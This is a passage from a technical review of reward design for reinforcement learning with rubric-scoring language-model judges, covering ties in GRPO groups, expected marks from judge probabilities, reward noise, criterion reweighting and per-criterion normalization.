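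The size of the effect depended on the judge and the subject. With gpt-oss-20b, the tied-group rate rose by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points. With the smaller Qwen judge, it rose by one or two points in medicine, but in science it rose from 4.7 to 25.3 per cent for one trained model and from 2.6 to 33.8 per cent for the other. The Qwen judge was also more lenient when given all the criteria together, answering True more often at every position in the list, especially in the early and middle parts.

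Judging the criteria together gave the higher test score in only six of 16 comparisons, and some of the losses were substantial. With the Qwen judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's ResearchQA score fell from 0.371 to 0.332. But the same model's RaR-Science score rose slightly, from 0.302 to 0.306, even though five times as many of its science groups tied. A developer with a capable judge can probably avoid the extra calls for separate judging with little loss in score, but one with a small judge should check the tie rate first.

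### A finer scale can reward the better failures

Garg and colleagues point out that a graded reward, even without judge error, can put a failed response above the group mean if the other failures are worse. This cannot happen with a right-or-wrong reward. In their example, a failed response has a reward of −1 and its group has a mean of −1.125. Its advantage before any division is +0.125, so GRPO makes the wrong answer more probable. In one batch from early in GRPO training, 18 per cent of all responses were failures with positive advantages.

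Their method, Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization (CoRPO), puts a floor under the group mean:

$$A_i = r_i - \max(c, \mu)$$

Here $c$ is the lowest reward that counts as correct. With $c = 0$, the failed response in the example gets −1 instead of +0.125. Once the group mean rises above $c$, the formula is the same as subtracting the mean. CoRPO needs a clear line between success and failure, which many rubrics lack. After training on programming problems, CoRPO was less accurate than GRPO on programming (an average of 65.5 per cent against 67.1) but more accurate on mathematics (61.7 per cent against 60.2).

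The task was to rate two solutions to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect, and the reward depended on how far the model rated the correct one above the other. Garg and colleagues tried ratings of −2, −1, 1 and 2, and whole numbers from 0 to 10, which they call a 10-point scale although it has eleven values:

| Test | Measure | 0 to 10 | Four values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Average accuracy over 16 attempts | 37% | 56% |
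| Programming | Correct at least once in 16 attempts | 85% | 83% |
| Mathematics | Average accuracy over 16 attempts | 50% | 53% |
| Mathematics | Correct at least once in 16 attempts | 82% | 82% |

With the longer scale, the model was as likely or slightly more likely to find the right order at least once, but it did so less consistently, especially on programming. Garg and colleagues suggest that small amounts of partial credit produced weak gradients. The model also had more to learn, because two ratings from 0 to 10 can form 121 combinations, compared with 16 on the shorter scale.

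These results are weak evidence about rubric judges. The model being trained used the scale, and its reward came from known answers, so there was no judge whose errors a coarse scale could hide. The comparison also used CoRPO, not standard GRPO, and includes no measure of variation between training runs. Still, it suggests that a long scale can make training harder even when every reward is accurate.

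### Exact rewards with two to eight levels

Feizi and colleagues rewarded clicks by their distance from the target, on a scale from −1 to 1. With two levels, the reward only distinguished hits from misses. With six, it was −1, −0.5 or −0.1 for a miss and 0.1, 0.5 or 1 for a hit, depending on the distance. Average accuracy over three benchmarks was 65.1 per cent with two levels, 65.2 with four, 65.2 with six and 64.8 with eight.

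They used RLOO (Relative Leave-One-Out), which compares each response with the mean of the others in its group. A little algebra shows how close this is to subtracting the group mean:

$$r_i - \frac{G\mu - r_i}{G-1} = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \mu)$$

RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation, so it doesn't magnify the small steps of a finer scale. With groups of eight, its advantage for each response is 8/7 of the score's distance from the group mean.

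The reward was calculated rather than given by a judge, so finer levels could add information without adding noise. They still made no difference, perhaps because the benchmarks count only hits and ignore how close a click came to the centre. There was also little room for improvement. In the main experiments, with six levels, the whole reinforcement learning stage raised the three-billion-parameter model's average on five benchmarks only from 66.4 to 68.4 per cent.

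Feizi and colleagues also tried a continuous reward, equal to 1 minus the miss distance divided by the longest possible miss, and report weak gradients. This is plausible with RLOO. If the longest possible miss is 2,000 pixels, clicks that miss by 20 and 60 pixels get rewards only 0.02 apart. RLOO leaves that difference small, whereas standard GRPO would have enlarged it.

### Why do the results differ?

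Judge reliability is the most natural explanation for the split in Zhang and colleagues' results. A finer scale should help more when the judge can place responses accurately on it, and ratings did work better with gpt-oss-20b. But two judges are too few to establish a trend, they differ in more than reliability, and the study did not measure either judge's signal-to-noise ratio.

The spacing of the values may also matter. Garg and colleagues' short scale has no middle value, so the model must rate each solution as right or wrong. Feizi and colleagues spaced their six levels unevenly. A near miss and a narrow hit differ by 0.2 on their scale, compared with 2 under the two-level reward. None of the three studies varied only the spacing while keeping the number of values fixed.

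Li and colleagues' work on film recommendations gives some direct evidence of how a finer scale affects the algorithm. The finest reward worked best with a constant divisor and worst with the group's own standard deviation. This agrees with the calculation for eight equal responses, where a fine scale is noisier than a coarse one under standard GRPO but less noisy without dividing by the standard deviation. However, nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with a judge's scores.

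Outside reinforcement learning, scales that produce very different numbers of ties can also lead to similar models. Gondara and colleagues used DeepSeek's scores to select training examples and fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on each selection. Models trained on accept-or-reject selections did slightly worse than those trained on 1-to-5 selections in all 12 comparisons, but no format beat another under more than one of the four evaluation judges. The experiment could reliably detect only win-rate differences of at least about three to five points, so finer scales may still have a smaller benefit.

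On coarse scales, the position of the cut-off matters more than the number of values. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) applied eight reward formulas to the same judge outputs for 6,000 responses, in 1,000 groups of six. A pass/fail reward gave credit to only 21 responses, so at least 979 of the 1,000 groups would have tied. A reward proportional to the rubric score was above zero for 62 per cent of responses. This finer reward needed no further judgments because it used differences that the judge had already recorded and the pass/fail cut-off had discarded.

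## Can the judge's uncertainty separate tied responses?

When a judge prints a 4, it has also calculated how likely the other marks were. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. At the point where the mark belongs, the judge therefore gives each of the digits 1 to 5 a probability, although only one of them appears in its answer. If the server returns these probabilities, the software can compute an expected mark, the average of the digits weighted by their probabilities:

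$$E = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p(k)$$

Suppose two responses both get a 4. For the first, the judge assigns 80 per cent probability to 4 and 20 per cent to 5, so the expected mark is 4.2. For the second, it assigns 80 per cent to 4 and 20 per cent to 3, so the expected mark is 3.8. Using the expected marks as rewards breaks the tie in favour of the first response. In a group with four responses of each kind, standard GRPO then gives the first kind an advantage of +1 and the second kind −1, instead of zero for all eight.

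The same method works for yes/no criteria. The probability of "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", replaces the verdict $c_j$ in the weighted sum. On the sodium bicarbonate checklist, two responses that pass all seven criteria both earn 1. If the judge gives "yes" 99 per cent on every criterion for both responses, except for 70 per cent on the second response's recommended dose, their rewards become 0.99 and 0.93.

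### Expected marks from two judges

In *Judging the Judges*, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the medical and science prompts from *Rubrics as Rewards* for 100 steps, with groups of eight responses. Each judge saw the whole checklist and gave a single mark without an explanation. They used a scale from 1 to 5 for the expected marks because each mark had to fit into one token.

They combined the expected marks of two judges and gave more weight to the more certain one. A judge's weight is

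$$c = \frac{1}{1 + \mathrm{Var}}, \qquad \mathrm{Var} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} (k - E)^2\, p(k)$$

A judge that puts 80 per cent probability on a mark of 4 and 20 per cent on 5 has a variance of 0.16 and a weight of 0.86. A judge evenly split between 2 and 5 has a weight of only 0.31. If one judge is certain of a 4 and another is evenly split between 2 and 5, the combined mark is 3.88, compared with 3.75 for a plain average of their expected marks.

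The researchers also masked responses on which the judges disagreed. When the two marks for a response differed by more than a set fraction of the scale's range, they replaced its reward with the mean of the unmasked rewards in the group, which made its advantage zero. The best threshold was 0.30 for medicine, or 1.2 marks on a five-point scale, and 0.40 for science.

GPT-4o-mini graded the trained medical models on 3,931 English HealthBench questions:

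| Judges used in training | Reward | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | | 0.257 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | Whole marks | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Whole marks | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole marks | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Average of whole marks | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Average of whole marks, with mask | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Weighted expected marks | 0.330 |
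| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Weighted expected marks, with mask | 0.364 |

Expected marks from two judges trained the best model when the mask was used, but without it they trained a slightly worse model than whole marks from either judge alone. The grader, GPT-4o-mini, had also been a training judge, so the researchers graded the answers again with GLM-5.3-Flash, which is from a different model family. The masked two-judge model still ranked first, scoring 0.355 compared with 0.332 for the best single-judge model. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test, the two-judge model scored 0.372 without the mask and 0.412 with it, and the best single-judge model scored 0.406. The difference between 0.412 and 0.406 is not statistically significant over five training runs.

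Training reward rose sooner in both runs that used expected marks, which the researchers credit to the finer distinctions. But on HealthBench, the unmasked run's final score was slightly lower than those of runs that used either of its two judges alone. Training rewards from different judges also aren't directly comparable, because a lenient judge gives the same responses higher rewards.

With the same two judges and the mask, switching from whole to expected marks raised the HealthBench score from 0.295 to 0.364. However, the scale probably changed as well, because the training settings list a ten-point scale for whole marks and a five-point scale for expected ones. Another model, trained with GPT-4o-mini's whole marks from 1 to 5 as the reward and both judges' marks determining the mask, scored 0.342. The researchers did not train with the expected marks of a single judge, which would have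 been the simplest test of whether the probabilities help.

Chance also accounts for an unknown part of these differences. The researchers used whole marks when they tested thresholds for the Gemini and DeepSeek pair. Thresholds of 0.25 and 0.30 then mask the same responses, because no gap between two whole marks on a five-point or ten-point scale falls between those values. Yet the two trained models scored 0.301 and 0.330 on 1,000 HealthBench questions. This 2.9-point difference between two runs with the same rule is larger than the best configuration's 2.5-point lead over the best single judge in the main results.

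Changing the weights had an even larger effect. The researchers replaced $c$ with the probability of the judge's most likely mark. In the 80/20 case, this lowers the weight only from 0.86 to 0.80. The score on the same 1,000 questions fell from 0.336 to 0.214, below the untrained model's 0.266. They conclude that the weight must reflect the whole distribution of marks, but unstable training could also explain such a large drop.

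### What the disagreement mask removes

The mask seems to matter more than the expected marks, since it raised the HealthBench score by 4.0 points for one pair of judges and 3.4 for the other. It removes responses from the update when their rewards are doubtful, but it does not separate tied responses.

In later runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the mask removed a quarter of 25,600 responses, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher mark in 99.6 per cent of those cases. The two judges therefore disagreed mainly because GPT-4o-mini was more lenient. One question was whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The checklist required responses to say that they should not, but one response said that overriding the refusal could be justified. Its expected mark was 4.99 from GPT-4o-mini and 1.96 from DeepSeek. The mask set its advantage to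 zero, although DeepSeek had correctly marked it down for failing an essential criterion.

If one judge always marks 1.5 points lower than the other, the mask removes every response in the group, even though both judges rank the responses identically and GRPO would cancel the constant difference. Subtracting each judge's group mean before measuring the disagreement would avoid this.

### Probabilities for yes/no verdicts

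In *SERPO*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared probabilities with hard verdicts more directly. Their method trains a model on a fixed set of prompts without reference answers or an outside judge. One frozen copy of the original model writes the criteria and another judges the responses. The judge reasons in writing about each criterion and then answers true or false, and the probability of "true" enters the reward. For criteria that describe a fault, the reward uses one minus this probability.

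With a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the full method scored 49.8 per cent on a set of 500 HealthBench questions, compared with 46.7 per cent when hard verdicts replaced the probabilities. The untrained model scored 32.3 per cent, so the version with hard verdicts made more than four-fifths of the full method's gain. The model had trained on these same questions. On two other medical tests, using probabilities instead of hard verdicts raised the score by 1.5 points and by less than 0.1 points.

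Wang and colleagues attribute the drop in performance with hard verdicts to ties between borderline responses. But their method also uses the probabilities to weight criteria. It keeps a small archive of good, middling and bad responses to each prompt and gives more weight to criteria whose scores separate them, so hard verdicts also affect which criteria survive and how much they count. The reported scores are averages over three evaluations, and the spread between evaluations (a standard deviation of 1.1 points for the full method) doesn't include differences between training runs.

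### Small judges

Probabilities might be especially useful with small judges, whose written verdicts are often wrong. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of getting a verdict from Qwen3 models. They had the model write it, compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", and used probes trained on verdicts from GPT-4o. These probes are simple classifiers that predict the verdict from the model's hidden state, the internal numbers from which it computes its next token.

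The table shows how well each method matched GPT-4o on science criteria. The measure is macro-F1, which averages the accuracy on met and unmet criteria and has a maximum of 1. The last column gives the score of a four-billion-parameter model after GRPO with the probe's probabilities as the reward, as graded by GPT-4o on 100 questions:

| Judge size | Written verdict | Yes/no probability | Probe | Model trained with the probe |
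|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4 billion | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 | 0.506 |

Yes/no probabilities matched GPT-4o better than written verdicts at every model size, but this does not show that the extra resolution helped, because Xie and colleagues turned each probability back into a verdict, with a 50 per cent cut-off, before making the comparison. If a judge always writes its more probable answer, the same prompt must give the same verdict either way. The difference therefore comes mainly from the prompts, one of which asked for a 0 or 1 in a box and the other for a "Yes" or "No", and from answers the software could not read. Xie and colleagues did not train a model with the yes/no probabilities as the reward.

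When the probes supplied rewards, the most accurate one trained the weakest model. Xie and colleagues looked at eight groups of four responses from late in training. The eight-billion-parameter probe gave every response a reward above 0.95, and the standard deviation within a group averaged 0.0005, compared with 0.032 for the 1.7-billion-parameter probe. Written verdicts from the eight-billion-parameter judge varied most, with an average of 0.102, and trained a model that scored 0.594. A continuous reward can therefore be more saturated than a yes/no one.

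Xie and colleagues suggest that the saturated rewards left GRPO with too little variation to learn from. But if the software divides by the group's standard deviation, it magnifies even differences of 0.0005 until the update is as large as usual. The problem would then be that such tiny differences in the probe's confidence hardly reflect quality. Either way, the evidence is one training run per judge, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the best and worst models barely overlap.

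### Training the probabilities themselves

A judge learns to give the right digit the highest probability, but ordinary training on whole marks does not teach it how to divide the rest. Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*, trained a judge to do this. It rates proposed steps for proofs in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematics. Experts had given each step fractional scores between 1 and 5 for logic, relevance to the current goal and clarity. The judge writes a critique and then a whole mark for each, and the training loss is

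$$L = L_{\text{text}} + 0.5 \cdot \frac{1}{3}\sum_{m=1}^{3} (E_m - y_m)^2$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the text, $E_m$ is the expected mark and $y_m$ is the experts' score. Steps that deserve 3.6 and 4.4 both get a written 4, but the second term pushes their expected marks apart.

Using the probabilities of single-digit scores works better than having the judge print a decimal score. A model writes 3.8 as several tokens, so the probability of the first token, 3, covers every score from 3.0 to 3.9.

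On 400 test examples, the new judge's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the experts' scores. The correlation was 0.73 for a judge trained on the same text without the extra loss, with its scores taken from the marks it wrote. The new judge ranked a correct step above a flawed one 84.6 per cent of the time, compared with 78.5 per cent for the other judge. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether expected marks order responses correctly. But the judges differ in both their training and how the software reads their scores, so the gain may not come from the expected marks alone. Ji and colleagues did not use their judge in reinforcement learning.

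### When confidence is a poor guide to quality

When a judge writes a critique before its verdict, the verdict's probabilities depend on that critique. Ji and colleagues found that random sampling sometimes changed the critique and therefore the probabilities of the marks, so they always had the judge choose the most probable token. This makes the score repeatable, but it still depends on a single critique. Suppose a judge would conclude that a response meets a criterion in 80 per cent of its possible critiques, and after each critique assigns a probability of 99 per cent to the matching verdict. A single call then returns 0.99 or 0.01, although the average over many critiques is 0.79. Two responses that both receive a favourable critique might differ only in the third decimal place.

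Asking for the mark first, as in *Judging the Judges*, avoids this dependence but loses any benefit of reasoning before the verdict. SERPO instead stretches the probabilities. For each criterion, its software maps the average probability for archived bad responses to 0 and the average for good ones to 1, provided the two are at least 0.05 apart. If those averages are 0.90 and 0.98, a probability of 0.94 becomes 0.5. This restores the spread but also enlarges any error in the probabilities.

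Badly calibrated probabilities are not always harmful in GRPO, because a judge that is equally overconfident about all the responses to a prompt still ranks them correctly. They do harm when the judge's confidence depends on something other than quality. This is most likely to matter when all the responses have received the top mark of 5, as in most ties from saturated rubrics. Doubt can then only lower the expected mark, so the expected marks rank the responses purely by the judge's certainty, and an unusual but excellent answer may score below a conventional one.

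Some developers can't get the probabilities at all. Gemini's interface did not provide them for *Judging the Judges*, and DeepSeek-V3.1 stopped returning them partway through the study, so the later runs used a different DeepSeek model. Probes need even more access, because hosted models do not normally reveal their hidden states. A developer who runs an open-weight judge can get both the probabilities and the hidden states.

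### Breaking ties with random noise

In *ReDit*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) add a random number with a mean of zero to each reward before computing the advantages. This method, called reward dithering, uses no information from the judge. They observed that in ordinary GRPO training on mathematics problems, the gradient sometimes almost vanished because most rewards in a batch were identical, and at other times spiked. They argue that the noise keeps the gradient from vanishing and encourages the model to try new solutions.

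They report that, on average, the method matched standard GRPO with about a tenth of the training steps and performed 4 per cent better after similar training times. The rewards in these experiments came from fixed rules, such as whether the final answer was correct, and not from a judge.

Noise unrelated to quality could help in two ways. It moves the parameters at random, which may get the model away from a point where it has stopped improving. In groups whose rewards differ, it also increases the standard deviation, so small differences are magnified less. For example, in a group with one 5 and seven 4s on the five-point scale, mapped to 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowers the average advantage of the 5 from 2.65 to roughly 1.75. Setting a minimum value for the divisor would similarly limit the magnification without the randomness.

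In a tied group, the noise is all there is. If every response has the reward $r$ and receives the noise $\epsilon_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{(r + \epsilon_i) - (r + \bar{\epsilon})}{\sigma_\epsilon} = \frac{\epsilon_i - \bar{\epsilon}}{\sigma_\epsilon}$$

where $\bar{\epsilon}$ and $\sigma_\epsilon$ are the mean and standard deviation of the noise in the group. The size of the noise cancels, so a standard deviation of 0.001 has the same effect as one of 0.1. A group that previously contributed nothing now produces a full-sized update in a random direction. Like a judge's random errors, these updates cancel only over many groups and make each training step less accurate. Without the division by the standard deviation, small noise would produce only small advantages, and the developer could control its effect.

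The theory behind the method does not settle the question either. Wei and colleagues rely on other researchers' theorem that training can be slow when a model's responses to a prompt earn nearly the same reward. The variance in that theorem comes from differences between responses. Fresh random noise raises the variance of the recorded rewards without changing any response's average reward, so the theorem does not imply that noise speeds up training.

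The term "dithering" comes from signal processing, where engineers add noise to a signal before rounding it. A value of 4.2 then rounds sometimes to 4 and sometimes to 5, and the average over many roundings is 4.2. Wei and colleagues add the noise after the reward has become a whole number, when the difference between 4.2 and 3.8 is already lost. Sampling the judge's digit from its own probabilities is closer to real dithering, since a response with an expected mark of 4.2 gets a 5 in one call out of five. Computing the expected mark from those probabilities gives the same average in a single call, without the noise.

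## Can the checklist be changed so that it separates the responses?

Expected marks and random noise leave the criteria as they are, but many ties begin with the criteria themselves. A criterion that all eight responses meet has no effect on their advantages, and neither does one that all eight miss. It adds the same amount to every reward, and subtracting the group mean takes that amount away again. For the weighted sum, the distance of response *i* from the mean is

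$$r_i - \mu = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{j} w_j\,(c_{ij} - p_j)$$

where $W$ is the total weight, $c_{ij}$ is 1 if response *i* meets criterion *j* and 0 if not, and $p_j$ is the share of the group that meets it. If everyone meets the criterion, $c_{ij}$ and $p_j$ are both 1. If no one does, both are 0. The term vanishes in either case, however large the weight. When all eight responses to the sodium bicarbonate question recommend the right dose, that Essential criterion drops out, and an Optional one may decide the whole update.

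Criteria that all or none of the responses in a group meet are common. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, sampled responses from two models to 1,300 prompts. Every response in the group met 17 to 26 per cent of the criteria, and no response met a further 20 to 33 per cent. About half of the criteria with the highest weights were of one kind or the other. *RuACT* (2026), which presents a method for using such criteria, reports a higher share from GRPO training on medical questions with groups of eight. It covers about 123,000 observations of a criterion in a group. Every response met the criterion in 36 per cent of them, and none did in 25 per cent. Three-quarters of the groups had criteria of both kinds.

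### Shifting weight to criteria that divide the group

Tyagi and colleagues change the weights during training. Their method, POW3R (Policy-Aware Rubric Reward), multiplies each criterion's human-assigned weight by a factor that starts at 1. After each pass through the training data, the software moves the factor part of the way towards

$$\hat{\alpha}_j = \mathrm{clip}\left(0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}}{\bar{g}},\ 0.67,\ 1.5\right)$$

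where $\bar{g}$ is the weighted average of the same square root over all criteria in the category, such as completeness or truthfulness. The square root is the standard deviation of the yes/no verdicts, which is largest for an even split and zero for a unanimous verdict. The software then rescales the weights so that every category keeps an equal share of the reward.

For example, suppose a category has four equally weighted criteria and the group has eight responses. Four responses meet the first criterion, one meets the second, and all eight meet the other two. The factors move towards 1.5, 1.30, 0.67 and 0.67 respectively, and the share of the category held by the two saturated criteria falls from 50 to 32 per cent.

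Standard GRPO cancels much of this shift when it divides by the group's standard deviation. If these four criteria were the whole checklist, taking weight from the saturated pair would enlarge the contributions of the other two, but the division would shrink them again. Only the ratio between those two would change, from 1 to 1.16. With several categories, the method also gives more influence to criteria that divide the responses in categories where most verdicts are unanimous. Tyagi and colleagues report that the spread of rewards within groups grew by 25 to 37 per cent and conclude that fewer groups tie, but new weights cannot break ties between responses with identical verdicts.

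The researchers trained three models on questions about images and three on HealthBench conversations, with three runs per setting, and scored the results with the original weights. Averaged over the six models, POW3R scored 2.2 percentage points higher than the fixed weighted sum. A simpler reward that only gave each category an equal share gained 1.0 point, so the changing factors account for about 1.2. Other researchers found smaller gains when they used POW3R, or their own version of it, as a baseline. *RuACT* reports gains of 0.2 and 0.8 points, and a study of item response theory described below reports about 0.9.

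Tyagi and colleagues also report that POW3R reaches a given score in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. On one image model, it passed 46 per cent by step 83, whereas the reward with equal category shares took 332 steps. This early lead is hard to explain, because the factors change only after a full pass through the 8,000 training prompts. Under the published settings, 83 steps cover at most about 2,700 prompts, so the two rewards should still have been identical at that point. The lead may be due to chance or to some other difference between the runs.

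*CompoWorld* (2026), a paper on training environments for agents, gives more weight to criteria that the model fails more often. A criterion's weight is proportional to $\lambda + 1 - p_j$, where $p_j$ is its pass rate and $\lambda$ is a small positive number that keeps every requirement in the reward. A criterion that one response in eight meets counts for more than one that seven in eight meet, whereas POW3R treats the two alike because their verdicts vary equally. Neither rule helps with a criterion that no response meets, since it contributes nothing to the gradient under any weight.

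A developer can also change the formula that turns verdicts into a reward. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* uses formulas that give partial credit and take account of the number of criteria, so that rewards vary even on prompts with long checklists. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and its accuracy on 500 heart-related HealthBench questions rose from 0.362 to 0.502. A clinician rated 61 per cent of its responses clinically acceptable and fewer than 2 per cent unsafe. The training also included a stage of imitation learning from worked answers and left out prompts with very short checklists, so the reward formula may explain only part of the improvement.

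### Treating criteria like exam questions

A weighted sum gives the same reward to all responses with the same total, whichever criteria they met. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, instead estimate how good a response must be to produce its particular pattern of verdicts. Item response theory is the branch of statistics that examiners use to compare candidates who answered different questions correctly. It gives each question a difficulty, $b_j$, and a discrimination, $a_j$, which describes how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. A response of quality $z$ meets criterion *j* with probability

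$$P_j(z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. A small network reads the prompt and the criterion and predicts both numbers. The software then finds the quality that best explains all the verdicts on a response, with a mild pull towards zero, and uses it as the GRPO reward. After each training step, it adjusts the network to fit the latest verdicts.

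Suppose that three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, that all have a discrimination of 1, and that quality has a variance of 1 before any verdicts are known. The model then gives these estimates:

| Easy criterion | Medium criterion | Hard criterion | Points | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | Met | Missed | 2 | 0.34 |
| Missed | Met | Met | 2 | 0.25 |
| Missed | Missed | Met | 1 | −0.25 |
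| Met | Missed | Missed | 1 | −0.34 |

The response that missed the easy criterion ranks lowest among those with two points, because a good response rarely misses it. The response that met the hard criterion ranks highest among those with one point, because a poor response rarely meets it. No fixed weights can produce both orders, because the first requires the easy criterion to weigh more than the hard one and the second requires the reverse.

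The method cannot break ties between responses with identical verdicts. Across twelve combinations of dataset and model, it produced 2 to 58 per cent fewer tied pairs than the weighted sum. Between 52 and 81 per cent of criteria had unanimous verdicts. These criteria can still affect the advantages because the method's estimate is not a sum, so they shift the estimated qualities by different amounts if the responses differ on other criteria.

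Yazdani and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with groups of eight and GPT-5.5 as the judge. Across four datasets, the trained model met an average of 75.1 per cent of the criteria, compared with 73.4 per cent after GRPO with the weighted sum. On medical and science prompts, the gain was largest on criteria that the untrained model often missed. But the scores of two other models barely changed (−0.2 and +0.1 points), and each result comes from a single training run.

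Breaking ties was probably not the main source of the gain. When Yazdani and colleagues set the difficulties from observed pass rates instead of from the text, the reward still separated patterns with equal totals, but the model scored about the same as with the weighted sum. It improved only when the difficulties came from the network's predictions, which may be steadier than pass rates from a few responses.

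The same model can also reduce the number of verdicts needed. After each batch of verdicts, the software picks the criterion expected to give the most information about the responses and skips those expected to give little. With only half of the criteria judged, the trained model's scores were within 0.1 points of those from the weighted sum of all the criteria. Using the weighted sum with a random half of the criteria lowered scores by 2.3 points.

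### Normalizing each criterion separately

Standard GRPO adds up the criteria first and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. *GDPO* reverses the order. Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) computes an advantage for each reward component, adds these up, and then standardizes the sums over the whole batch. With yes/no criteria as the components, the advantage before this last step is

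$$A_i = \sum_j w_j\,\frac{c_{ij} - p_j}{\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}}$$

and a criterion with a unanimous verdict contributes nothing.

The paper illustrates the purpose with two groups, each containing two responses scored on two yes/no rewards. The total scores are 0 and 1 in the first group, and 0 and 2 in the second. Standard GRPO gives both groups advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 (using the sample standard deviation), although the better response in the second group beat the other on both rewards. GDPO gives the second group −1.41 and +1.41.

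Separate normalization also preserves the difference between important and unimportant criteria across groups. Suppose the eight responses to a prompt differ only in that one meets an Optional criterion with a weight of 0.3. Standard GRPO gives that response an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would for an Essential criterion. GDPO multiplies the 2.65 by 0.3, giving 0.79 before the batch step.

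Within a group, however, GDPO gives more influence to lone verdicts, those that set one response apart from all the rest. If the judge wrongly passes one response on a criterion that all eight should fail, that response gets +2.65 on that criterion, regardless of the verdicts on other criteria. In standard GRPO, differences on the other criteria increase the shared standard deviation, which reduces the error's effect. In GDPO, the gap between passing and failing is 3.02 (from −0.38 to +2.65) on a criterion that only one response meets and 2 on one that splits the group evenly, so a lone verdict counts 1.51 times as much when the two criteria have the same weight.

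The methods thus adjust the weights in different directions. The table shows how much meeting a criterion counts relative to meeting an evenly split one with the same assigned weight. The POW3R figures are for a category with one criterion of each kind and fully adjusted factors. The *CompoWorld* figures use a $\lambda$ of 0.1.

| Responses that meet the criterion | Weighted sum | POW3R | *CompoWorld* | GDPO |
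|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 1 | 0.81 | 1.63 | 1.51 |
| 4 of 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 of 8 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 1.51 |

POW3R's rule is the safest of these when the judge is unreliable, because a single dissenting verdict is more likely to be an error than an even split is. But if the judge is reliable, a lone success on a hard criterion may be the most useful observation in the group, and POW3R reduces its weight.

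*GDPO* reports better results than standard GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming, including up to 6.3 per cent higher accuracy on competition mathematics for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The reward components were properties such as correctness, format and length, which a program can check without a judge's errors. *APE* (2026) uses GDPO to train a model that improves prompts for image generators. This setting is closer to rubric scoring, because a vision-language model scores separate test points.

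### When criteria conflict

Two criteria can each separate the responses in a group but cancel out when their scores are added. Suppose a checklist gives equal weight to brevity and completeness. If four responses are short but incomplete and the other four are complete but long, each response meets one criterion, so all eight get the same reward and the same advantage.

Normalizing each criterion separately does not help here, because the four short responses get +1 for length and −1 for completeness, which cancel out. *GDPO* describes a similar case with three responses, whose verdicts are 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, and claims that the method gives them non-zero advantages. With equal weights the advantages are zero, because the two sets of normalized scores are opposites. When the weights are equal, GDPO can break a tie across the whole group only if at least three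 criteria divide the group. For example, if four of eight responses meet only criterion A, two meet only B and two meet only C, the first four get −0.15 and the others get +0.15.

The developer has to decide which of the conflicting criteria matters more. Unequal weights can express this, but *GDPO* reports that a model may optimize for the easier reward even when the harder one has a larger weight. The paper recommends making the easier reward conditional on the harder one. For example, a response would earn credit for brevity only if it is complete enough.

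Criteria may also fail to separate rival answers because they are too general. Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, give the example of a speaker who says "Nice job", which could be praise or sarcasm. Checking whether the tone contradicts the words distinguishes the two, but checking for a smile doesn't, because people smile in both cases. In their method, a frozen copy of the model is given the different answers in a group and writes tests that would favour one answer over another. It then checks these tests against the recording or text, and the answer with the best balance of evidence receives the reward.

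On PrefEval, a benchmark that measures whether a model respects a user's preferences, a nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 75.4 per cent after this training, compared with 56.5 per cent with fixed checklists in the style of *Rubrics as Rewards*. The gains on three other benchmarks were 2.9 to 5.9 points. These results are averages over three training runs, so they are more reliable than most in this area. But the method replaces the whole reward, so the tests' wording is only one of several differences.

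### Splitting saturated criteria and teaching unmet ones

If every response in a group gets the same verdict on a criterion, that criterion cannot separate them in a weighted sum, whatever the weights or normalization. *RuACT* therefore replaces part of each such criterion with more specific child criteria. A language model proposes these from the question and the original criterion, without seeing the responses. The judge applies them to the current group, and the software keeps up to three on which the verdicts differ. For a criterion about the recommended dose of sodium bicarbonate, a child criterion might be whether the response states how quickly to give it.

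The original criterion keeps half of its weight, and its children share the other half:

$$w_j\left[0.5\,c_{ij} + \frac{0.5}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} c_{ijk}\right]$$

Here $m$ is the number of children and $c_{ijk}$ is the verdict on child *k*. With a weight of 1.0 and three children, a response that meets the original criterion and two of the children earns 0.83. The criterion and its children together never earn more than the criterion's original weight.

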